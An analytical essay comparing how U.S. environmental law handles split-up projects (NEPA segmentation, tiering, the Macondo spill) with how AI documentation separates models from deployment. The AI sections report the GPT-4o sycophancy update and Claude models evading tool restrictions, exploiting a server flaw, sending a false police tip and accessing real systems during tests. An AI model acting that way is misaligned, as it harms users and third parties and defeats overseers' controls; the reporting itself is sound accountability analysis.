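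The Forest Service also said it could study the combined effects later, when it reviewed the sales. The judges objected that a finished road would tilt that decision toward approving the sales. Suppose the timber is worth 10, the road costs 6 and logging does 5 in damage. Together, the road and the logging lose 1, so the agency should build nothing. But once it has built the road, it can't recover the 6, and logging now gains 5. Two reviews in sequence would therefore approve a project that a single review would reject, even if neither contained an error.

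The court required a full statement covering the road and the sales together, but it did not make the agency prove that the timber was worth more than the road (Environmental Law Reporter, *Thomas v. Peterson*, 1985). According to Hapke's article on the decision, also titled *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the court was the first appeals court to interpret the council's regulations on connected actions and cumulative effects.

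Later judges disagreed about how far *Thomas* went. A year after that decision, a district court cited it in a case about a road along the Yaak River in Montana and the timber sales near it. The court found that the road and the sales were not connected, partly because people had logged there since 1968 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). The Ninth Circuit then decided that the Forest Service had broken the law (Environmental Law Reporter, *Save the Yaak Comm. v. Block*, 1988). Both courts had *Thomas* as precedent, but they differed on how much an existing use of the road should count.

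A private developer may also avoid a combined review if its project could go ahead without the federal part. *The Importance of Independence* (2015), a note by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a wind farm on 12,000 acres of private land in California whose developer asked the Bureau of Land Management for an access road across federal land. The developer could have built a road over private land instead, so the Ninth Circuit treated the wind farm as independent of the federal road, and the bureau did not have to assess the two as one project. This reasoning is sound if the private road was a real option. But the developer who wants the permit is also best placed to describe such an alternative, and never has to build it.

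### Four upgrades to one pipeline

The pipeline in *Delaware Riverkeeper* carries gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. Its owner, Tennessee Gas, laid a second, wider pipe beside the old one on the eastern half of the route. The company asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for permission in four separate applications:

| Project | Application or approval | New pipe |
|---|---|---|
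| 300 Line | Approved May 2010 | About 130 miles, in eight sections |
| Northeast Supply Diversification | Applied November 2010 | 6.8 miles |
| Northeast Upgrade | Applied March 2011 | 40 miles, in five sections |
| MPP | Applied December 2011 | 7.9 miles |

The last three projects filled the gaps left by the first. FERC wrote a short assessment of the Northeast Upgrade in November 2011, found no significant impact, and approved the project the following May. During that review, each of the other three projects was at some point either under construction or pending before FERC.

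Environmental groups sued. By their figures, the Northeast Upgrade alone cleared 265 acres of forest, while the four projects permanently deforested 628. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since one counts clearing and the other permanent loss. Both are also only sums, like the 12 divided units in the example. The groups were concerned about broken-up habitat and the edges of clearings, a harm that disappears from review when a project is split and that the acreage does not include.

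FERC defended the split on the grounds that each project had its own contracts with gas shippers. Edwards found this unconvincing, because FERC requires companies to line up customers before they build. By FERC's reasoning, the company could have asked for approval a hundred yards at a time, as long as it signed a contract for each piece. No customer took gas from the Northeast Upgrade in particular, since all the gas ran the whole length of the line. FERC's lawyers also argued that one end point was "no more logical than another", in effect conceding that the end points were arbitrary.

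The strongest evidence that the projects were connected came from the company's finances. The first project added 350,000 dekatherms of daily capacity with 130 miles of pipe, and the Northeast Upgrade added 636,000 with 40 miles. Each new mile in the later project added about six times as much capacity because the earlier project had done the expensive work. Tennessee Gas gave this explanation when it asked FERC to let it combine the costs of the two projects in its prices. FERC thus had a request in which the company relied on the connection between the projects, and an environmental assessment that left that connection out.

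The court ruled against FERC on segmentation and on cumulative effects. Edwards stressed that timing mattered to the result. If a decade had passed between the first project and the third, the gap would have suggested that each was useful by itself. Considering timing is sensible because nobody can plan for every later extension of a pipeline, but it also lets a company avoid the rule by waiting. Tennessee Gas said it had not known at the start that it would end up rebuilding the whole line. Edwards accepted that this might be true but considered it irrelevant, because the connections were plain by the time FERC reviewed the Northeast Upgrade.

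Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that FERC had to redo its work but would not have ruled on segmentation. Several of the projects were already complete, so in practice the agency could only write a better analysis of cumulative effects. Brown saw no reason to enter "the murky waters of backwards-looking segmentation review" for the same result. She also said the challengers had raised the issue late, which is hard to reconcile with a November 2010 comment, quoted in the majority opinion, accusing the company of "segmenting" its upgrades. Judge Laurence Silberman joined Edwards's opinion because it emphasized timing, but he thought Brown had a good point.

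Brown was right about what a court can achieve once the pipe is in the ground. The Northeast Upgrade corresponds to the third part in the earlier example, where the running total reaches 12, so an accurate total would have required a full study even then. But that study could not have restored the choice among routes for the whole line. Brown's alternative has also become less secure since FERC dropped its requirement to analyse cumulative effects, because a challenger bringing the same case now would have to find that duty in the statute.

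### The railway and the oil

The Supreme Court considered a harder kind of split in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, wrote an impact statement of about 3,600 pages. The Board noted that the line would probably lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse the effects of either. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the Board's approval partly for that reason, and the Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit's decision without dissent.

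Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, reasoned that NEPA requires an agency to study the proposed action, which here was a railway. In his view, the wells and refineries were separate projects that other people might decide to build later and elsewhere, and the board had no power to regulate them. He wrote that deciding how far a study should extend involves many judgments about facts and feasibility, so courts should accept any reasonable choice the agency makes. He also thought that lower courts had turned a modest procedural law into a means of delaying construction for years.

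Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, reached the same result with a shorter argument. By law, a railway must carry any lawful freight its customers bring, and the board could not refuse a licence because of what those customers might do with the oil. A study of the refineries could not have changed the board's decision, so NEPA did not require one. Sotomayor's reasoning suggests that an agency should study such harm if its own statute lets it refuse a project because of it. Under Kavanaugh's reasoning, the agency could usually leave the harm out if it came from a separate project that the agency did not regulate.

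The majority did not abolish the rule against splitting. Effects of the railway itself still count even if they appear far away or years later, as when polluted water runs downstream. The opinion also leaves open that agencies may have to review projects together when they are interrelated and close in time and place. The challengers in *Delaware Riverkeeper* would have a fair chance of winning again, because one company built one line under one regulator within about three years. So would those in *Thomas*, since the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber.

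The oil, on the other hand, is a good example of a consequential component. Moving it was the main commercial reason for the railway, and a reader who wanted to know how approval would affect the region would ask about the wells first. Kavanaugh would answer that the board could do nothing about the wells and that the authorities who license them can study them. This division of labour is reasonable if those authorities do the study before the railway makes the wells profitable. The Forest Service's road shows what can go wrong when the study comes too late.

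In September 2025, a lower court, the D.C. Circuit, applied *Seven County* to a gas pipeline. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, wanted to replace a coal-fired unit with a gas turbine, and FERC approved the pipeline to supply it. Environmental groups argued that the pipeline and the power plant were connected actions. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Sierra Club v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), the court held that the duty did not apply. It reasoned that, after *Seven County*, agencies need not analyse projects they have no authority to regulate, and FERC had no authority over the plant.

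The dependence was at least as strong as in *Thomas*, because the pipeline's purpose was to feed the turbine, but the court based its decision on who regulated what. It also let FERC assume that TVA would build the turbine even if FERC rejected the pipeline, so the turbine was in both of the scenarios that FERC compared. The omission was still smaller than in the railway case, because FERC had counted the turbine's greenhouse gas emissions and the retirement of the coal unit, and TVA, as a federal agency, has its own duties under NEPA.

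The professional association NAEP reviewed 32 substantive NEPA rulings from 2025 and found that FERC had won all eight of its cases. That record is not limited to claims about splitting projects, and it could be the result of good assessments or of deferential judges.

A test based on an agency's authority makes some splits much easier to defend than others. If one agency must permit both a mine and its road, it will struggle to justify separate reviews. If the mine is on private land and only the road needs a federal permit, the agency can probably leave out the mine, however large it is. Many projects are divided this way, including the Dakota Access oil pipeline, most of which ran over private land. A developer can benefit without deceiving anyone, because the split already exists in who owns the land and how powers are divided between agencies.

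### The trees at East Potomac Park

The most recent prominent dispute over splitting concerns the public golf course at East Potomac Park in Washington, D.C., which President Trump wants to turn into a championship venue. In February 2026, a preservation group and two golfers sued the Interior Department and the National Park Service. According to *League v. Department of Interior* (Coombe, 2026), their complaint relied on NEPA, the National Historic Preservation Act and the statute that governs the Park Service. They brought all three claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies.

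By then, the site had already received 30,000 cubic yards of fill, which the challengers' brief, Democracy Forward's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Stay* (2026), describes as an early step in the redevelopment. The government said that no redevelopment plan existed beyond the "conceptual" stage and that it would give notice before making irrevocable changes, as Roberts (2026) recounts in *How Judge Reyes Became the Lorax*. In July, Judge Ana Reyes declined either to block the plans or to dismiss the suit, according to WTOP News' *Judge won't stop East Potomac Golf Links plans* (2026).

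Over a holiday weekend in October, with less than a day's notice, the government cut down hundreds of trees on the course. NPR's *A judge halted D.C. golf course renovations* (2026) puts the number at 430, and Roberts at nearly 530. Officials testified that the felling was unrelated to the redevelopment and followed vegetation recommendations in a 2019 Park Service report. Reyes called that explanation "pretextual". Most of the report's other recommendations had gone unaddressed for seven years, hundreds of the felled trees were healthy, and the president had posted on the morning of a hearing about the trees that work on the course would begin "immediately".

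On October 26, Reyes issued a preliminary injunction, an order that protects the site until the court decides the case. The injunction, which rests mainly on NEPA, forbids further damage to the trees without the court's permission and requires ten business days' notice before any closure or irreversible change. *Trump Attacks Biden-Appointed Judge After Block Extended on DC Golf Course* (Castro, 2026) reports that Reyes found that the redevelopment plan was final, that the challengers would probably prove violations of NEPA, and that the government had improperly tried to divide the project into smaller parts. These findings are about who is likely to win, and a full trial could change them.

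The government then announced that it would close the park on November 15, citing safety and the end of the golf operator's lease. *Judge Blocks Trump Administration From Closing Park in Golf Course Battle* (Parry, 2026) reports that Reyes blocked the closure the day before and again found that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. When Reyes asked at a hearing whether officials were carrying out the president's directive, the government's lawyer said yes. ABC News' *Judge temporarily blocks Trump from moving ahead on Washington public golf course* (2026) reports that the Justice Department stressed afterwards that the order did not stop anyone from planning a new course.

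The administration has appealed both the October injunction (Law360, *Trump Admin Appeals Block Of DC Golf Course Work*) and the November restraining order. The D.C. Circuit had not ruled on either appeal by late November. Castro reports that Reyes has extended the ban on closing the park until December 12 and will hold another hearing on December 8. Both orders predate the act of December 3, so they are a poor guide to what a judge could order in a similar case filed now.

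By Reyes's account, the government took one step, the tree felling, out of the redevelopment and attributed it to an older, more innocuous project, whereas Tennessee Gas divided its project into equal parts. An agency that does this successfully avoids studying the felling as part of the redevelopment, and when it later studies the redevelopment, it can compare the new course with a park that has already lost its trees. Insisting that no final plan exists also helps the agency, because NEPA does not require it to review what nobody has proposed. The president kept announcing the plan in public, which gave the challengers unusual help in answering that argument, and an agency that said less would be harder to catch.

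### The European Union's rule

European law addresses splitting by considering the combined effect of projects. The Environmental Impact Assessment Directive (1985) lists some projects that always need an assessment. For many others, each member state may set a size below which none is necessary. Such thresholds encourage developers to split projects, and the EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *Commission v Ireland* (1999). Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares. Companies had industrialised extraction and were steadily destroying valuable bogs, but no peat project had ever had an assessment.

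The court held that nobody may get around the directive by splitting projects. It added that a country which ignores cumulative effects could let every project of a certain type escape assessment, even if together they do significant damage. In American terms, the peat cutters were more like "cumulative actions", the category that the council dropped in 2020, because they did not depend on each other as the road and the timber did in *Thomas*. In a 2008 case about Madrid's ring road, which the city had rebuilt as a series of separate projects, the court told Spanish judges to consider how close together and how similar the works were, and how they interacted. Reviewing each project separately leaves out the harm caused by their interaction.

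The court has also refused to let a national border divide a project for the purposes of assessment. A planned power line between Austria and Italy exceeded the 15 kilometres above which the directive requires an assessment for such lines, but only about 7 kilometres of it lay in Austria. In 2009 the court decided that the length of the whole line counted, so Austria had to require an assessment even though it had no authority over the Italian section. This reasoning is close to the opposite of that in *Sierra Club*, although the American case concerned a pipeline and a power plant rather than one continuous line.

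The European rule also has a gap. Under the directive, authorities deciding whether a smaller project needs an assessment must consider its effects together with those of "existing and/or approved" projects. This is the running total of 3, 7, 12 and 18, and it has the same weakness. An authority considering the first part can't count the later parts unless it can show that they already belong to the same project, and by the time the total is high enough to matter, the early parts have their permits. *Kleppe* covers proposals that are still pending, while an agency can still refuse them, but only if they are all before the same agency at once.

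## How AI documentation separates the model from its use

A person who asks a chatbot for advice is using more than a trained model. The company behind the chatbot has added standing instructions and filters, and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations and a tool for opening web pages. Tennessee Gas split its pipeline into four applications, but an AI system is already split, because different teams and companies build the parts and each tends to write only about its own. A model card describes the model, which *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares, as others have, to an engine that can't go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering.

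### Five boundaries and the harms that cross them

The documents usually divide an AI system along five boundaries. Each harm in the table needs both sides of its boundary.

| Boundary | The two sides | A harm that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product | A model that tends to agree with people; an app that offers it as a companion | The model confirms a vulnerable user's delusions night after night |
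| Model and its surroundings | A model; the tools, permissions, memory and standing instructions around it | The memory holds a secret, and the web tool sends it to a stranger |
| One update and the next | A version with a system card; the changes the developer makes afterwards | Several changes that look harmless singly make the model flatter its users |
| Testing, internal deployment and public release | A test with the safeguards switched off; a live internet connection | The model breaks into a real company's computers during a supposed simulation |
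| Developer and the firm that builds on the model | The developer's safety training; a customer's retraining of the model on its own data | The retraining weakens the model's refusals, and the customer lets it advise patients |

Willison (2026) describes a demonstration of the second harm, in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude leaked personal details because it had both stored memories of the user and a tool for opening web pages. A developer could test the memory for accuracy and the tool for reliability, publish both results, and never discover the leak. In the previous section's four-part project, the reviews missed 6 of the 18 units of harm in the same way.

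### What the surveys of documentation measure

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 65 percent covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60 percent named out-of-scope uses. The 65 percent figure is rough, because a caption in the same paper puts coverage of safety topics at often less than half.

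The researchers also built an automated scorer and ran it on 50 models for less than $3. It searches the web for a model's documentation, and three language models grade what it finds on each topic by majority vote. The topics are worth 100 points in total. Deceptive behaviour is worth 4, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on it, and they lost 148. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, and 116 of 200 on child safety. A few large developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80 percent overall, while most others scored below 60.

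The scoring scheme also has a boundary problem. It gives 4 points for a model's architecture and 2 for the hardware, but has no heading for tools, permissions, memory or internal deployment (a developer's use of the model inside the company). A developer could get full marks without mentioning any of them. The 80 percent is therefore a fair measure of how well those companies document their models, but it provides little information about the second and fourth boundaries.

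A larger study looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, although the developer usually keeps the training data and code private. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and searched their cards for safety terms from a US government list:

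| What the researchers looked for | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 |
| A licence | 425 |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 106 |
| Terms about information security | 288 |
| Terms about harmful bias | 183 |

A keyword search can show that a card mentions bias, but not that anyone tested for it. A card stating that its developer had never tested for bias would presumably count among the 183. In the safety passages, Chae and colleagues found many general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", but nothing about how anyone had tested the model or under what conditions its safeguards failed. The cards also rarely listed other models that had shaped the one described, for instance by generating its training data. A firm that builds on such a model can't tell where the model's refusals came from or what might weaken them.

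The study found no link between a model's popularity and the quality of its card, even though more people depend on popular models. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many governance terms a card contained, while who developed the model mattered a good deal. Demand from users does not seem to produce fuller cards, at least among models that are free to download.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* surveys 30 agents, AI products that use tools to carry out tasks, rather than only the models inside them. For 25 of the 30, the developer had published no internal safety results. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with published safety tests of the agent itself. Most of the 30 ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a customer could often read a long document about the model and nothing comparable about the agent. The December 2025 edition of the *Foundation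 Model Transparency Index*, which academic researchers compile, found that what happened after release, including who used the models and with what effects, was among the subjects on which developers disclosed least. Developers scored about 40 out of 100 on average, down from 58 a year earlier, though the researchers had changed many of the questions.

All four studies count what developers publish, not what they test. If 35 of the 100 cards in the *Atlas* contain nothing on safety evaluation, anywhere from none to all of those 35 models may have been evaluated. The counts can even miss a document that exists. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up about 19 percent of the 500, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because the cards and licences don't refer to it. Missing tests also need a different remedy from unpublished ones, because a duty to publish would reveal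 tests that developers kept private but would not by itself make them run new ones.

A developer can also say what it has left out. Anthropic (2025) limited a risk report to sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report excluded deliberate misuse by people and problems such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Readers therefore know to look elsewhere for those subjects. Unless a developer explains itself afterwards, as OpenAI did in 2025, outsiders can rarely tell whether it never tested for a risk or tested for it without reporting the test.

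### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes its safety tests in a system card for "big new launches". Updates between those launches changed the model people were using but did not necessarily come with a new card.

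The April 2025 update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory, and recent data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

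Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes 5 points off a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 2. With any one change, the answer still scores −3 and training discourages flattery, but with all three it scores +1 and training encourages it. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would see no flattery.

OpenAI did not stop at testing the changes singly. It also evaluated the combined model, in four ways:

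- Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, and with answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
- Experienced staff talked to the model. Some of them thought that it "felt" slightly off.
- A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users. They seemed to like it.

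None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress, not to block a launch. It went ahead with the launch after seeing good results, although a few testers were uneasy.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will get good ratings in the test.

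OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

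The system prompt may have helped cause the flattery as well as fix it. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery. OpenAI attributes it to the training. Both could have contributed, but a document about the model alone would cover only the training.

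In the same article, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, points out that the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had named the risk in one document, but its launch process had no test for it. The case differs from *Delaware Riverkeeper*, where the regulator never assessed the pipeline as a whole. OpenAI did assess the whole model, but not for the risk that mattered. An accurate card listing every test it had run would still have left out sycophancy.

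OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let behavioural problems block future releases, to add sycophancy tests, and to explain known limitations even for small updates. It kept at least part of that promise. The GPT-5 system card, released that August, includes sycophancy tests, according to Mamirov and colleagues.

### Real harm from Anthropic's tests

A system card usually describes the model as customers will receive it, with its safeguards in place. But several of the best-documented harms of 2026 happened during testing, either before a release or unconnected to one.

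On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on actions its Claude models took on real websites. The report says Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the server belonged to a university and that the unpaid fee was for searching a state agency's database.

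According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a test called for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On July 18, it filled in the tip form on a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police first heard of this when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found the entry among the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

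Few people would worry about any one part of this arrangement. A model that finishes its tasks is useful, random web pages make a varied test, and most forms on the internet are harmless. Together, these parts allowed a model to send police invented evidence about a murder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 does list an assessment of the model's safety in autonomous work. But the company wrote the card for a release, nine months before the tip, and the test that staff ran the following summer was not part of that release.

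Anthropic describes the real-world effects as minimal. Nothing in the known cases contradicts this, but as Rijo points out, the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs in which such behaviour occurred. One workaround in ten test runs would suggest something very different about the model from one in ten million. The evidence on internal deployment is even thinner, because most of the cases came from a review of tests. In October Anthropic was still searching its staff's everyday use of Claude and the environments in which it trains new models, so the small number of known cases from internal use may reflect the unfinished search rather than a low number of incidents.

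The month before, Anthropic had given better figures for more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission during tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed some transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth case was among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as severe.

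A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave a much higher rate. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, or 21 percent, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. This test differs too much from the four earlier cases for a direct comparison. But in this test and the earlier cases, the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's generally released models carry, which is normal when measuring what a model can do. The safeguards section of a system card, even if accurate, therefore describes protection that was missing during these tests.

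Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the summer's incidents to poor operational security and to two traits of the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic deserves some credit for having described both traits in earlier system cards. The cards thus covered the models' contribution to the harm, but even a careful reader could hardly have known that a testing partner's simulation was connected to the internet.

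Anthropic also reported on the other half, in standalone reports published within months. It describes these as supplements to the cards, which accompany each release, and to its risk reports, which come out every three to six months. A hospital that wants to know how Claude behaves with a live web connection must now find and combine at least three kinds of document. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably. The tools blocked every case in the October report, but the company already knew about those cases.

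### Which boundaries recent cards cover

Mamirov and colleagues briefly reviewed documents from five developers in late 2025. The online guide *Reckless Agentic Behavior* discusses a sixth, the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows where each document covers more than the model itself.

| Document | Contents that go beyond the model | Boundary covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Protections at the level of the whole system; attacks by several outside groups of testers | Model and product |
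| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 | Risks of autonomous work; hacking tests on practice networks | Model and tools |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Destructive actions inside a coding tool; results from monitoring; advice to early users | Model and tools; developer and builder |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Safeguards; retraining and compression of the model | Developer and builder, in part |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Mainly training data, architecture and safety tests of the model | None clearly |
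| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Mainly refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous knowledge | None clearly |

The reviewers recorded what each of the five documents emphasised, so "none clearly" doesn't prove that Google or xAI left these subjects out, or that they ran no such tests. The question matters a good deal for xAI because Grok also answers people inside the social network X. None of the six entries shows a developer assessing how later updates might combine. Developers mostly handle updates by writing a new card, which may refer to an older one.

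The Mythos Preview card goes furthest in evaluating the model together with its tools, because Anthropic tested the model inside Claude Code, a product that lets it edit files and run commands. In one set of tests, testers supplied the opening of the model's response to see whether it would continue a bad course of action. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 percent of these cases, compared with 40 to 48 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These figures could help a customer decide whether to give the model access to a company's files.

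The same card includes results from a monitoring system, which found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its outputs. Release tests leave out this kind of evidence because it comes from the model in use. To judge the harm, a reader also needs to know how many outputs the model produced and what the restrictions were for. At just under 0.01 percent, ten million outputs would contain almost 1,000 circumventions.

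Some companies document products separately from models. Sidhpurwala and colleagues count 22 system cards from Meta that explain how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people. Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" for its Copilot assistants, covering the data they use, their safety limits and the controls customers have. These documents cover the product side of the first boundary well. But someone buying Copilot still has to read Microsoft's note alongside the card for the underlying model, and the danger may come from how the model and the product work together.

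### The case for separate documents

There are good reasons to keep the documents apart. One model may be used in thousands of products, most of which its developer will never hear of. If a model can work with any of ten optional tools, firms can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of tools, even before they add standing instructions or memory. Nobody can test every set, and a card describing them all would be unreadable. A firm that picks one set knows its own customers and can test that set properly. Sidhpurwala and colleagues therefore suggest treating the model card as one part of a larger system card, so that the developer describes the model once and each firm describes the product it builds.

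The argument for separating a model from its use is strongest for open-weight models. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers of these models often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with a downloaded copy. Making these developers answer for every later use would be like asking the railway board in *Seven County* to regulate oil wells.

The argument that a developer can't foresee every use is much weaker when the developer also builds the product. OpenAI ran ChatGPT and chose its memory, its instructions and the date of each update, so in April 2025 it had one main combination to examine, not 1,024. Anthropic ran the test that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither harm depended on an unknown customer using the model in an unforeseeable way. Developers shouldn't leave out the arrangements they chose themselves just because they can't foresee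 every other one.

Even with outside builders, the division of labour works only if each side gives the other what it needs. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would state which other models shaped the model, how its developer trained it to be safe, and how it behaved in safety tests. The developer can provide all of this without predicting what anyone will build. If the card also states that the developer tested the model without web access, a firm that adds a web tool knows that the combination is untested and that the firm is responsible for testing it. Otherwise, the firm may reasonably assume that the developer has already tested it.

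## Relying on an earlier assessment

Government agencies, like firms that build on an AI model, can wrongly assume that an earlier assessment covered a danger. When an agency prepares a narrow assessment under NEPA, it may rely on an earlier, broader one for some matters instead of studying them again. Lawyers call this tiering. Tiering keeps every part of a project under some kind of review, but an effect can still go unstudied if each assessment omits it because the other is expected to cover it.

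### How tiering works

Suppose a government plans to open twenty mines in one river basin. The agency in charge first writes a full statement on the programme, covering shared issues such as the mines' combined effect on the river. When a company later applies to open one of the mines, the agency writes a shorter review that summarises the relevant parts of the first statement and refers readers to it for the rest. The agency also checks whether anything important has changed, then studies what is particular to the site, such as a village just downstream.

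Tiering saves a great deal of work. If the common matters take 400 pages and each site takes 50, twenty separate statements would total 20 × 450 = 9,000 pages, while the tiered reviews would total 400 + (20 × 50) = 1,400. The broad statement is also the best place to study how the mines affect one another, because the agency writes it when the number of mines can still be changed. Tiering is therefore a good remedy for segmentation when it is done well.

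The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) sets out the rules of the time. An agency could tier when it moved from a general plan to a particular site, or from an early stage of a project to a later one. The later review could focus on issues ready for a decision and leave out those "already decided or not yet ripe".

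An agency can misuse an earlier assessment by putting off the study of an effect, then later claiming that the effect was already covered. In a broad statement, it writes that the collapse of a mine's waste dam depends too much on the site to study yet. Five years later, in its review of one mine, it writes that the broad statement already covered accidents. Both claims may be accurate, because the broad statement may well have a chapter on accidents, but nobody has worked out what a collapse would do to a nearby village. A reader would notice the gap only by comparing the two documents, which may come from different offices.

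### The Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. Oil poured from BP's Macondo well, almost 5,000 feet below the surface, until the company capped it in mid-July. The well had gone ahead under a categorical exclusion. Before BP applied to drill, however, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, had discussed oil spills in two full impact statements and an environmental assessment.

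| Document | Type | Spill size it dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year leasing programme, April 2007 | Full statement | 1,500 barrels from a platform; 4,600 from a pipeline |
| Eleven lease sales in the Gulf, April 2007 | Full statement | 4,600 barrels modelled; larger spills mentioned |
| Lease Sale 206, which included BP's tract, October 2007 | Environmental assessment | "Greater than 1,000 barrels", relying on the lease-sale statement |
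| BP's exploration plan, 2009 | Company document, outside NEPA | Worst case of 162,000 barrels a day |
| MMS's approval of that plan, spring 2009 | Categorical exclusion | None |
| MMS's four drilling permits, May 2009 to April 2010 | Categorical exclusion | None |
| The actual spill | | 4.9 million barrels leaked, of which about 4.1 million entered the Gulf |

The well leaked up to 62,000 barrels a day. At that rate, it would have taken less than two hours to exceed the 4,600 barrels that MMS had modelled. The final total was more than 1,000 times the modelled amount.

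In *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a report for Congress, Alexander (2011) traces MMS's low spill estimates to historical records. For the five-year programme, MMS predicted nine large spills over forty years and assumed that a large spill from a platform would be about 1,500 barrels. It concluded that so little oil, released in deep water, was unlikely to reach many of the places where it could do serious harm. The estimates covered production and transport, but apparently not exploratory drilling, which BP was doing at Macondo.

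The lease-sale statement described spills of more than 1,000 barrels as "low-probability events". Three pages later, it put the chance of at least one in the central Gulf over forty years at 69 to 86 percent. Alexander found another figure elsewhere in the statement, a more than 99 percent chance of a spill exceeding 10,000 barrels. The two figures must cover different sets of wells or activities, because every spill above 10,000 barrels is also above 1,000. Either figure gave MMS good reason to expect a large spill eventually, yet it did not model one larger than 4,600 barrels.

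MMS also calculated the likelihood of a spill using only spills in US waters since 1964. This excluded Ixtoc I, an exploratory well in the Mexican part of the same gulf that blew out in 1979 and released about 3.5 million barrels, although the agency did discuss the damage it caused. Ixtoc was relevant because the pressure in a well does not depend on which country's waters it is in, though MMS could have argued that Mexican equipment and rules were different.

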